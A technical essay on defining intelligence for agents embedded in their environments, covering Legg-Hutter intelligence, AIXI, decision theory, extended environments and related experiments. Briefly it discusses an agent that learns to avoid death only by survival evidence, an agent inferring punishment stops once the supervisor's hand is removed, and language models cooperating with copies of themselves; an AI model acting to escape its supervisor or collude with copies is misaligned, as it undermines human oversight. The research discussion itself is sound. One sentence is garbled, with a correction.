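# Defining the intelligence of an agent that is part of its own environment

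## What the standard definition of machine intelligence leaves out

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have never agreed on what intelligence is, and the tests psychologists use on people are of limited help. An IQ score compares a person with a population of other people, but machines have no settled population, and two machines may differ in their senses, speed and tasks. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, therefore proposed an absolute measure. They started from an informal statement, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed each part of it mathematically. The result, Legg-Hutter intelligence, is the best-known formal definition of machine intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, still treats the agent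 that maximises this score as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence.

The standard definition places the agent outside the world it acts in. Real agents are embedded, meaning that their environment contains them, runs them and can alter them. For example, a chess program runs on a computer that needs power and can break, and a programmer who lives in the same world wrote its code. How to define intelligence for embedded agents is an open problem. The standard definition is the natural place to start, because anyone who replaces it must decide how to handle each thing it leaves out.

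### Agents, environments and rewards

The framework comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from a reward signal. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The history is the record of everything they have exchanged so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history (or the probability of each action, if the agent randomises). An environment is a similar rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter treat the agent as its policy. A policy is different from the program that computes it, because two programs can compute the same policy even if one takes a second and the other takes a century.

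Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a guessing game. Before each toss of two coins, the player guesses whether they will show 0, 1 or 2 heads. A right guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. If the coins are fair, the policy "always guess one" wins half of the rounds, and "always guess two" wins a quarter. If the coins are heavily biased, a policy that adjusts its guesses based on a count of past results will eventually beat "always guess one". The environment's reward rules define success, so the framework needs no separate statement of the agent's goal.

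Rewards from different times must be combined into one number, and the method can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. The steady agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the explorer leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. The usual solution is to discount later rewards, but then each discount rate gives a different definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so the trade-off between early and late rewards is part of each environment. The value of a policy in an environment is then its expected total reward, a number from 0 to 1.

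### The weights and the formula

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter weight them by simplicity, arguing that intelligence tests already reward a preference for simple explanations. For example, people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10 rather than 58, even though the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

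Kolmogorov complexity makes "simple" precise. The complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long record of coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to its own length. Each extra bit of program halves the weight, so an environment of complexity K receives weight 2^(−K). A universal prior is a probability distribution of this kind, one that covers all computable hypotheses and favours the shorter ones. (The weights depend on the reference machine, a dependence that turns out to matter a good deal.)

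The score of a policy π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the intelligence of the policy π. E is the set of computable environments with total reward at most 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that π earns in μ.

To see the formula at work, consider only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 4 bits, and two agents.

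| Environment | Weight | Reward of A | Reward of B | A's contribution | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.03125 | 0.0625 |
| Total | | | | 0.281 | 0.3125 |

B scores slightly higher than A, even though A earns the full reward in the environment with the most weight. Without the weights, B would lead by 2.5 to 1.5. If A also earned the full reward in the 4-bit environment, the two would tie. An agent that earned the full reward in all three environments would score 0.4375. The complete definition also sums over infinitely many other environments, whose weights shrink fast enough to keep the total below 1.

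Legg and Hutter's measure gives higher scores to agents that do well across many environments. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, plays one fairly complex game superbly but fails at almost everything else, so they rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. A high score also doesn't guarantee success in any single environment. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" Answering "yes" wins each of the first twelve notes, but at the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes". A player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern may survive. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer because the evidence supports it, and following evidence improves an agent's average performance over all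 environments even if it leads to harm in a particular one.

AIXI is the policy with the highest possible score. Hutter devised it first, and the intelligence measure grew out of its equations. At each step AIXI considers every computable environment, weighted by the universal prior and by how well that environment predicted the history so far. It looks ahead through all possible sequences of actions and responses up to some horizon, assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run this, since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI is optimal only on average under the prior, and that other policies do better in particular environments. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) adds that AIXI learns to predict the value of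 the actions it takes, but generally not of those it leaves untried.

### An agent computed somewhere else

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons, and has no reason to think that the game is simulating the player. *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) describes the same arrangement as two computers, Alice and Everett, that can affect each other only by printing symbols on each other's input tapes. Bensinger calls such models Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate things that interact. A Cartesian definition of intelligence therefore assumes that the agent is computed outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and observations.

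The Legg-Hutter formula is Cartesian in several respects. V(π, μ) treats the policy as a finished function whose next action is available whenever the environment needs it. Thinking uses no time, memory or energy, and Legg and Hutter explicitly place no limits on the agent's internal workings. A program that takes a century per move therefore scores the same as one that takes a second, provided that they make the same moves. The environment's responses depend only on the history, so no environment can read the agent's code. The policy also stays the same throughout, so whatever happens, the next action is the one that π assigns to the history.

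The last of these assumptions leads to the best-known example in the field. The wiki entry *Anvil Problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI would at some point "drop an anvil" on its own head "just to see what happens". Suppose someone builds a close approximation to AIXI, gives it a robot arm and leaves an anvil within reach of the computer that runs it. Each of its hypotheses is a program that takes in its actions and returns observations and rewards. Such a program can predict that the camera image will go black after the anvil lands, but it cannot represent the anvil ending the current calculation, because in every hypothesis the actions keep arriving from outside. The planning step also assumes that all later actions will be the best ones. So the approximation does not expect a falling anvil to end its calculations, and if it has never tried dropping one, it may rate the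 experiment as worth trying.

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) considers whether training could fix this, with a human supervisor who cuts the reward whenever the arm moves towards the anvil. But the agent learns what the supervisor punishes, which may not be what is dangerous. It may notice that punishments come from a hand near a button and correctly infer that they will stop when the hand is gone. Some dangers also give no graded warning. A rescue robot has to work close to cliffs, where its first wrong step would destroy it.

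Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) point out in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that some programs in AIXI's prior stop producing output. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it will die, and prove that a reward-maximising agent treats it exactly like entry into a permanent state with zero reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an agent that knows how its environment works will avoid certain death whenever some other action has positive value. If the same rewards are shifted down to run from −1 to 0, the agent seeks death, because zero is now the highest reward it can get.

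So AIXI does have something like a concept of death, but it is a poor guide to danger because AIXI learns only from histories it survived. Suppose an agent gives equal probability to a safe world and to one that kills it with probability 0.1 at each step. If it is still running after 20 steps, which has probability 0.12 in the dangerous world, its credence in that world has fallen from 50% to about 11%, even if that world is the real one. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that, along the history AIXI actually lives through, its estimated probability of death tends to zero whatever the true risk. AIXI may still expect death from actions it has not taken, so it will not necessarily drop the anvil on itself.

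Alteration seems to me-free reasoning a harder case than death.

 

(Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should read "Alteration is a harder case than death.")

Bensinger's example is a pill that rewrites the agent's memories or code. Suppose that taking it gives an immediate reward of 0.1, that the original policy would go on to collect 0.5, and that the rewritten program will collect nothing. Taking the pill is then worth 0.1 and refusing it is worth 0.5, but a calculation that assumes the original policy will continue values the pill at 0.6. A Cartesian agent can represent part of the truth, since "after the pill, the arm no longer responds to commands" describes an ordinary computable environment. But it has no built-in link between the computer it sees in the room and its own reasoning, so it has no special reason to favour that hypothesis before it is too late. *Anvil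 Problem* mentions a proposal to fix this by redefining how AIXI acts after histories that contain actions it would not have chosen. That may well help in practice, but it does not change how the agent is scored.

### Three ways to value a choice

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, trace much of the difficulty to the word "choose". A player outside a game can treat it as a function from button presses to results and pick the best input. An agent inside the world has no such function, because its own action is one of the facts about the world. Scoring or advising the agent requires saying what would have happened if it had acted differently, and decision theorists disagree about this. For example, suppose two copies of one program play a game in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each earns 2, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other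 earns 0.

Evidential decision theory values an action by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that the agent takes the action. If a player is 99% sure that the copy will do the same, cooperating is worth 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 and defecting is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02, so the player cooperates. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* counts it as an advantage that the theory never chooses a less desirable act over a more desirable one. Wyeth and Hutter show that a version of AIXI which predicts its own actions and its observations with one joint distribution reasons in roughly this way, because each action it takes changes its beliefs about the world.

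Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about, taking the dependence of outcomes on options to be "causal rather than merely evidential" (*Causal Decision Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the formula U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K), where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. The probabilities P(K) are the same for every action the agent considers. If p is the probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 1 + 2p. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever p is, so two causal reasoners both defect and get 1 each.

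Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. It values a choice by the logical consequences of the decision procedure producing that output, wherever anyone runs or predicts the procedure. The two players run the same procedure, so "cooperate" is worth 2 and "defect" is worth 1. In McAllister's formal version, given in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), the procedure evaluates whole mappings from inputs to outputs before it looks at its input, then applies the best mapping to the input it receives. UDT can therefore differ from evidential decision theory too. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. After seeing tails, evidential and causal reasoners both refuse to pay, as *Updateless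 Decision Theory* notes, although both would have agreed to beforehand. UDT values the policy of paying at half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, so an agent that follows UDT pays.

Whether that is rational remains in dispute. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a close relative of UDT, objects that some situations reward irrational people, so ending up richer does not prove that one chose well. Demski and Garrabrant also describe a technical difficulty, using the example of an agent that can take either $5 or $10. If the agent already knows that it will take the $10, the probability of its taking the $5 is zero, and the conditional value of taking the $5 is 0/0, which is undefined. An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. Suppose it searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $0, and takes the $5 if it finds one. If such a proof existed,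 the agent would take the $5, and the claim about the $10 would be true only because a conditional with a false premise counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true. If a system can prove that implication, then by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

### The choices and the tests

Any definition of intelligence has to settle seven questions. Legg and Hutter's answers are coherent, but each has alternatives. "Utility" here means a number that measures how good an outcome is.

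| Choice | Legg and Hutter's answer | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| What is scored | A policy | A program, or a physical pattern such as the activity of a brain |
| Which worlds count | All computable environments with total reward at most 1 | Worlds that contain the agent |
| How worlds are weighted | By 2^(−K) | By a prior that also uses facts about the agent or its hardware |
| What runs the agent | Nothing in the environment | A computer in the world, with limited speed and memory |
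| Whose utility is used | The environment's reward signal | The agent's own goals, or its creator's |
| What is held fixed when the agent varies | The whole environment | Only what does not depend on the agent's program |
| What the agent is compared with | Nothing; the total stands alone | The best possible agent, or policies drawn at random |

The choices interact. In the game between copies, suppose the environment contains a copy of a cooperating program. If the agent is replaced with a defector and the environment is held fixed, as in the Legg-Hutter formula, the defector earns 3 against an opponent that is no longer its copy. If the copy changes along with the agent, the defector earns 1. What is scored also matters, because the copy is of a program, and a policy alone does not determine which computations in the world count as the agent. The formula also lacks a baseline. Some environments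 give the full reward whatever the agent does, so even a policy that does nothing has a positive score, and the score alone does not show how much of it is due to the agent.

Three tests help to compare the proposals. The first is whether a definition can represent a world that contains a copy of the agent, or a predictor that runs its code, and give a defensible account of what else changes when the agent changes. AIXI has trouble representing such worlds. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI is not among the environments that the first one considers.

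The environment may also alter the agent. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study agents whose code is part of the environment, which can read and modify it. Such an agent's score has to depend on what its program turns into, so a definition fails if it counts rewards that only the undamaged original would have collected.

Finally, the world may contain the agent's creator, the process that put its program in place, such as a programmer, a training run or evolution. For example, a programmer who knows the ten-digit code to a safe can write a one-line program that opens it on the first attempt, while a program that has to search may need ten billion attempts. The one-line program does better because the programmer knew the code. A definition passes this test if it distinguishes success that comes from the creator's knowledge from success that comes from the program's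 own search, and if it specifies what happens to the programmer's choice when we imagine a different program in the agent's place.

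## Scoring an agent in environments that can simulate it

The smallest change that makes the standard definition cover a world with a copy of the agent in it is to give the environment the agent itself as an extra input. An ordinary environment computes the next observation and reward from the history alone. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) define an extended environment, which computes them from both the agent and the history. It can run the agent on any history, including one that never happened, and use the result to compute what it returns. The paper compares this to an obstacle course, where spikes might ordinarily appear when the player steps on a certain button. In the extended version there is no button, and spikes appear if the player would have stepped on it had it been there.

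People who know how an agent tends to behave can respond to its policy, much as an environment that simulates the agent can. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has picked. Careful days bring fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys, so this trial favours careful driving. But if a whole fleet drives carefully and everyone knows it, other drivers start to cut in, and journeys become much longer. The result depends on the car's policy as well as on what the car does that day.

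### The extended score

The new score has the same form as the old one:

Υ_ext(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every well-behaved extended environment μ.

"Well-behaved" means that the environment is computable and that its total reward lies between −1 and 1 for every computable agent. (Legg and Hutter's range was 0 to 1, but here the total can also be negative.) An ordinary environment is an extended one that ignores its extra input, so the sum still includes all the usual tasks. The score exists only for computable agents, because the environment needs the agent's program to simulate it. AIXI, which has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, therefore has no extended score. Alexander and colleagues note that machines with access to an oracle could fill this gap, but they don't pursue the idea.

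The definition also requires the environment, which receives the agent's program, to respond in the same way to every program that computes the same policy. Programs with the same policy therefore get the same extended score, as they do with the Legg-Hutter score. This requirement is hard to reconcile with one of the paper's own examples, which rewards an agent for acting as it would with half its learning rate, the setting that controls how far each new experience shifts its estimates. A program with a nominal rate of 0.2 that halves the number before using it computes the same policy as a program with a rate of 0.1. Since programs with the same policy can have different learning rates, the definition, read strictly, excludes any environment that depends on the learning rate.

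Instead of simulating the agent, an ordinary environment could let it act, rewind to an earlier state, and then send it down a different path. But Alexander and colleagues argue that the agent would remember the first path, and the memory might change what it does on the second. Running a separate copy of the agent avoids this problem.

### Identical behaviour, different scores

An agent's policy specifies what to do after every history, including many that can never occur. If an agent always turns left at the first junction, it will never face a history that begins with a right turn. Alexander and colleagues call a history possible for an agent if every past action in it is the one the agent would have taken at that point, and impossible otherwise. Two agents are "traditionally equivalent" if they act alike on all possible histories. In any ordinary environment, such agents take the same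 actions and receive the same observations and rewards, so they have the same Legg-Hutter score.

Two agents that always take the same actions can have different extended scores. The proof uses two actions, a and b. The first agent always takes a. The second does too, except that it takes b if the history shows that its first action was b, with the same observation and zero reward before and after that action. This history never occurs when the second agent actually interacts with an environment, because its first action is always a. But an environment can begin by simulating the agent on that history. It gives a reward of 1 if the agent would take a and 0 otherwise, and gives no reward afterwards. The first agent gets 1 and the second gets 0, although both only ever take a.

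This gives different rewards in one environment. To make the totals differ too, Alexander and colleagues pick a reference machine on which this environment has almost all the weight. They admit that this machine is unreasonable, so the proof leaves open how much the totals of two such agents would differ on a more natural machine.

Because of this result, a definition based on behaviour has to specify what counts as behaviour. The extended score measures behaviour only if the term covers the agent's whole policy, including its entries for impossible histories, and not just what the agent does in the ordinary worlds it could meet. Even then, nobody could establish an agent's score just by watching it, however long they watched. They would have to run copies of it and give those copies false memories. This is easy with software (anyone who operates a language model can insert a reply that the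 model never gave and see how it continues), but nobody can do it with a person.

The wider meaning also lets a program's accidental behavior count toward its score. A programmer who is sure that a history will never occur has no reason to care what the program would do after it, yet that behavior affects the score. This seems reasonable if something in the world actually runs the program on such histories, but hard to defend otherwise.

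### The Tempting Button

Alexander and colleagues' Tempting Button environment shows how ordinary learning goes wrong. On each turn, the agent enters a room that has a 25% chance of containing a button. If there is a button, the agent earns 1 for pushing it and loses 1 for leaving it alone. If there isn't one, the agent's actual action doesn't affect the reward. Instead, the environment runs the agent on the same history with a button added to the current room, and bases the reward on what the agent would have done.

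| Room | Agent pushes, or would push | Agent doesn't push, or wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Button (25% of turns) | +1 | −1 |
| No button (75% of turns) | −1 | +1 |

An agent that pushes every button averages 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.5 per turn. An agent that never pushes averages −0.25 + 0.75 = +0.5. An agent that pushes with probability p averages 0.5 − p, so it does best never to push, as long as it can't predict which rooms will have buttons. But whenever a button is in front of the agent, pushing it earns 2 more than leaving it and doesn't reduce the agent's later rewards.

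Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms in this environment for 100,000 steps each, repeating the test with five random seeds. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action leads to in each situation. DQN does the same but stores its estimates in a neural network. A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. The last column below is calculated from the formula 0.5 − p and assumes that each agent pushed as often in simulated rooms as in real ones.

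| Agent | Average reward per turn | Implied rate of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | almost 100% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to push each button would average zero, and all four did worse. PPO lost the least, but this is not evidence that it had worked out the rule, because an agent that was slower to learn to push would also have lost less.

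Bell and colleagues had already proved a theorem that explains why Q-learning and DQN fail. They call a policy ratifiable if, given that the agent has this policy, no available action has a higher expected reward than the ones it takes. They show that if such a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, provided that the learner's estimates become accurate and its random exploration dies away. "Never push" is not ratifiable. An agent with that policy would find, when it occasionally experimented, that pushing earned 1 and not pushing lost 1, so its estimates would move it towards pushing. The damage would appear in the other rooms, where none of the agent's actions seems to make a difference.

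Such learners can succeed in some environments that respond to their policy. Bell and colleagues report that some of them learn to play rock-paper-scissors optimally against an opponent who knows their policy, by choosing each move a third of the time. In other cases, they never converge. In one old puzzle, Death predicts which of two cities a traveller will choose and waits there. The only ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time, which a learner can't do if it nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate.

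Alexander and colleagues argue that good average performance in extended environments requires self-reflection, meaning acting on considerations about one's own hypothetical behaviour. Tempting Button supports this less than it first seems to. An agent could push every button for 1,000 turns, leave every button for the next 1,000, and then keep whichever rule earned more. It would lose about 500 in the first stage, gain about 500 in the second, and average 0.5 per turn from then on, or about 0.49 over the full 100,000 turns. This agent compares whole policies by their results, where Q-learning compares single actions, and it never examines itself. So at least some extended environments reward trial and error with whole policies, and a high score in them is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

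### An agent that freezes in impossible situations

If two agents can behave identically in every ordinary environment and still score differently, a programmer may be able to raise an agent's score without changing anything it does in those environments. Alexander and colleagues propose a way to do this called the reality check. The modified agent first checks whether it would have taken every action in its history. If so, it acts exactly as the original agent would. If not, it repeats its first action forever. In an ordinary environment, the second case never arises.

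They expect this to help because it makes the agent's simulated copies predictable. One of their environments gives an agent a reward of 1 if it acts as it would have acted had all its past rewards been zero, and −1 otherwise. The environment checks this by running a copy of the agent on the same history with the rewards set to zero. A Q-learner's actions depend on its rewards, so sooner or later the altered history will contain an action that the copy would not have taken. The modified copy then freezes. From then on, the environment gives 1 whenever the agent repeats its first action and −1 otherwise, which any competent learner can pick up.

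A harder test combined extended environments with CartPole, a standard task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The combined task is like balancing the pole with a choice of joysticks that differ only in colour. The agent loses reward when it picks a colour other than the one the extended environment calls for. In one version, this is the colour it would have picked if all its rewards had been zero. In the other, it is the colour it would have picked with half its learning rate. DQN and PPO ran for 10,000 episodes with and without the reality check, ten times each. The check clearly improved both algorithms' performance on both tasks.

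Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2022), in a draft with the same title, also gave results for a larger set of 25 extended environments. They paired each environment with an opposite version that reverses the sign of every reward, so an agent that ignores its environment scores zero across each pair. Without the pairing, a broken agent that never pushes anything would score +0.5 in environments such as Tempting Button. Each agent ran for 100,000 steps in each environment, again with five seeds.

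| Agent | Original score | Score with reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Simple hand-written rule | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Q-learning | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| DQN | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| A2C | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| PPO | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The check raised the score of all four learning algorithms. But the best agent was the hand-written rule, which takes the first action that has never led to a punishment after the current observation. Alexander and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the battery. They also warn against ranking the algorithms by these scores, since they tested each only with its default settings.

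The reality check does nothing in Tempting Button, because the environment changes only the latest observation and all the past actions in the simulated history are the agent's own. The check can also lower a score, because an extended environment could punish any agent whose copies freeze. Alexander and colleagues find such environments contrived and conjecture that simple environments would mostly favour the check. Whether they do depends on the reference machine, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that an agent that is optimal on one machine can score close to the minimum on another.

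The proof that a modified agent never freezes in reality assumes that the agent's record of its own past actions is correct. An embedded agent may not meet this assumption, because it runs on a physical computer, where a memory fault or an intruder could alter the record. If even one entry were altered, the agent would then treat the real world as impossible and repeat a single action forever.

The experiments also depend on a faithful copy of the agent. The software gives the environment an untrained copy, which the environment trains on whatever altered history it needs. This works only if two copies with the same training always act identically, so Alexander and colleagues had to modify the standard algorithms to remove independent randomness. An agent that keeps notes in a shared file would also break the method, because the copy could overwrite the original's notes. Some extended environments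 are too slow to run. One rewards the agent for acting as it would if its history had happened in reverse order, so it has to train a new copy from the beginning at every step.

### Evidence from newer agents

These are early results from small learning algorithms, and nobody appears to have repeated them on the agents of 2026, though some recent experiments come close. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that keeps a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities to all of them, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome. In a version of Newcomb's problem, where the reward depends on a prediction of the agent's choice, it found the optimal policy at every level of predictor accuracy. But its programmers had given it the full table of payoffs and the predictor's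 accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The difficulty in Tempting Button is learning the rule from rewards alone.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game the two copies played in the previous section. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%. Six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the similarity was 80%, but it stopped cooperating at higher levels. GPT-4o mixed its choices at every level. So most of these models can use the fact that another player resembles them if they are told about it. They may also believe what they are told too readily, since Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random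 noise.

An agent could also do well in extended environments by predicting its own behaviour, but current language models are poor at this. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve model configurations behaved in nine evaluations and asked each to predict its own results. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" instead of about themselves worked just as well, at 0.28. Larger models were better at predicting how AI systems behave but no better at picking out their own tendencies. Training a model on records of its own behaviour helped a little, but it also changed the behaviour, so the model's predictions partly described how it behaved before the training. An agent that learns about itself in an extended environment faces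 the same problem, because the environment responds to the agent as it is now.

Other findings are more favourable. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes work in which models trained to predict their own answers did better than other models trained to predict those same answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) judges the evidence for privileged self-knowledge to be mixed overall. But predicting oneself in words is a different task from earning reward. For example, the agent that tries two rules for 1,000 turns each would do well in Tempting Button without being able to say anything about itself.

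### The diagonal environment

An environment that can inspect agents can treat one differently from all others. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that always gives a reward of 0 to one particular agent and 1 to every other agent. Such an environment exists for each agent, so no agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment, even in the long run. This is a diagonal argument, which constructs, for each agent on a list, a case in which that agent fails.

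An agent can fail even in an ordinary environment if it contains a trap. Suppose the agent must first choose between two unmarked doors, one leading to reward forever and the other to none. Whichever door it picks is the wrong one in some environment. But this agent lacks only information, because if it knew what a successful agent had done, it could make the same moves and earn the same reward. In the diagonal environment, the target gains nothing by copying another agent's moves, or even by knowing exactly how the environment works.

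In Orseau and Ring's framework the agent's code is part of the environment. If the environment recognises its target by that code, a programmer can rescue the agent by adding a line that does nothing. Alexander and colleagues' definition rules out such an environment, because it treats two programs for the same policy differently. A slower version does satisfy their rule. List all finite histories in some order. At step n, the environment runs the agent on the first n histories, pays 0 if all its answers match the target's, and otherwise pays 1. The target earns nothing for ever. Any agent with a different policy must differ from it somewhere on the list, and from that point on it earns 1 at every step. (Shrinking the payments over time keeps the total within bounds.)

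The slower version of the diagonal environment only runs the agent on hypothetical histories, just as Tempting Button does. It is therefore hard to exclude the diagonal environment as unfair for responding to which agent it meets rather than to what the agent would do.

A weighted average can still work when such environments are included. A program for the diagonal environment has to include a description of its target, so if the target takes 1,000 bits to describe, the environment has a weight of roughly 2^(−1000). Very simple agents lose more because their shorter descriptions give their diagonal environments more weight. The argument does rule out defining the most intelligent agent as one that no other agent beats in any environment. A definition that lets environments inspect agents must specify each environment's weight, and its ranking of agents will depend on those weights.

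### Copies inside the environment, the agent outside

The extended score passes the copied-agent test. In the game between copies, an extended environment can use the agent itself as the second player. Replacing a cooperating agent with a defecting one then changes the opponent too, and the reward falls from 2 to 1. Alexander and colleagues' library includes a game of this kind, in which the agent tries to outguess its own copy.

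The sum also includes an environment whose second player is a fixed program that always cooperates, where the defector earns 3. As long as a cooperator is playing, both environments produce the same history. They differ only in what would happen if a different agent took its place. Each environment therefore has its counterfactual built in, and the prior sets how much weight each one gets. That is enough to average over all environments, but not to score an agent in one actual world where a second computer runs similar code. Anyone doing that must first decide whether the second computer counts as the agent or as part of the environment.

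The agent also remains outside the world in the other respects. An extended environment runs copies of the agent, but the original runs elsewhere, with unlimited time and memory. Training a copy on a false history doesn't change the original. No extended environment can destroy the original or rewrite its code, so the score fails the test of alteration, as the Legg-Hutter score does. Orseau and Ring propose letting the environment compute the agent, and they count the programmers as part of that environment too.

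Extended environments don't model the agent's programmer, so the score doesn't separate the programmer's insight from the agent's. The reality check raised PPO's score on the battery from 0.07 to 0.33 without changing its learning algorithm. Alexander and colleagues had worked out that an impossible history is a sign of simulation and wrote a rule to exploit it, but the whole gain counts as the agent's own.

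## Choosing a prior under which the agent can predict itself

An extended environment can run copies of the agent, but the agent may have no hypothesis in which this happens. To reason about a world that contains a copy of itself, an agent needs a prior that gives such worlds some weight. AIXI's prior gives them none, because it includes only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, through estimates that rise towards the true value. AIXI has to weigh infinitely many of these environments against one another, and no program can approximate its choices in that way. AIXI is therefore harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its prior excludes both worlds that contain a second AIXI and the complete world made up of AIXI and its surroundings.

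Weaker agents have the same problem. Suppose an agent considers every program that needs at most one second per step. If it runs all of them to make its predictions, it needs far more than a second per step itself, so it isn't one of the programs it considers.

### The grain of truth

A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives some positive weight to the process that really generates the agent's history. Kalai and Lehrer introduced this condition in 1993 in work on repeated games. If the weight is w, the agent's total expected prediction error over all time is at most log₂(1/w) bits. Even a weight of 2^(−100) limits the expected total to 100 bits. Because the total is finite, the agent's predictions must eventually become almost perfect, which is not guaranteed if its prior lacks a grain of truth.

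The condition is hard to meet when agents predict one another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google, describes the difficulty as a loop. Each of two players has a weighted list of strategies that the other might follow. Suppose the first player's best reply to its beliefs is not on the second player's list. The second player can add it, but this changes the second player's beliefs and so perhaps its own best reply, which may then be missing from the first player's list. To avoid this loop, the players need a list that already contains the best replies to beliefs over the strategies on it.

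*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) retells Kalai and Lehrer's example of a small list of this kind, for two players who repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma forever. Each strategy on the list cooperates until a set round, or until either player defects, and then defects forever. The list also includes a strategy that never defects first. A player who is sure that the other will first defect in round 10 does best to start defecting in round 9, and that strategy is on the list too. But the list works only for this game, which both players must know in advance. The set of all possible strategies would cover every case, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every strategy a positive weight.

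### Predicting actions and observations together

The most direct fix is to apply the ordinary universal prior to the whole history, so that the agent predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. When it considers an action, it updates its hypotheses as if it had seen itself take that action, then predicts what will follow. This version of AIXI reasons roughly as evidential decision theory recommends.

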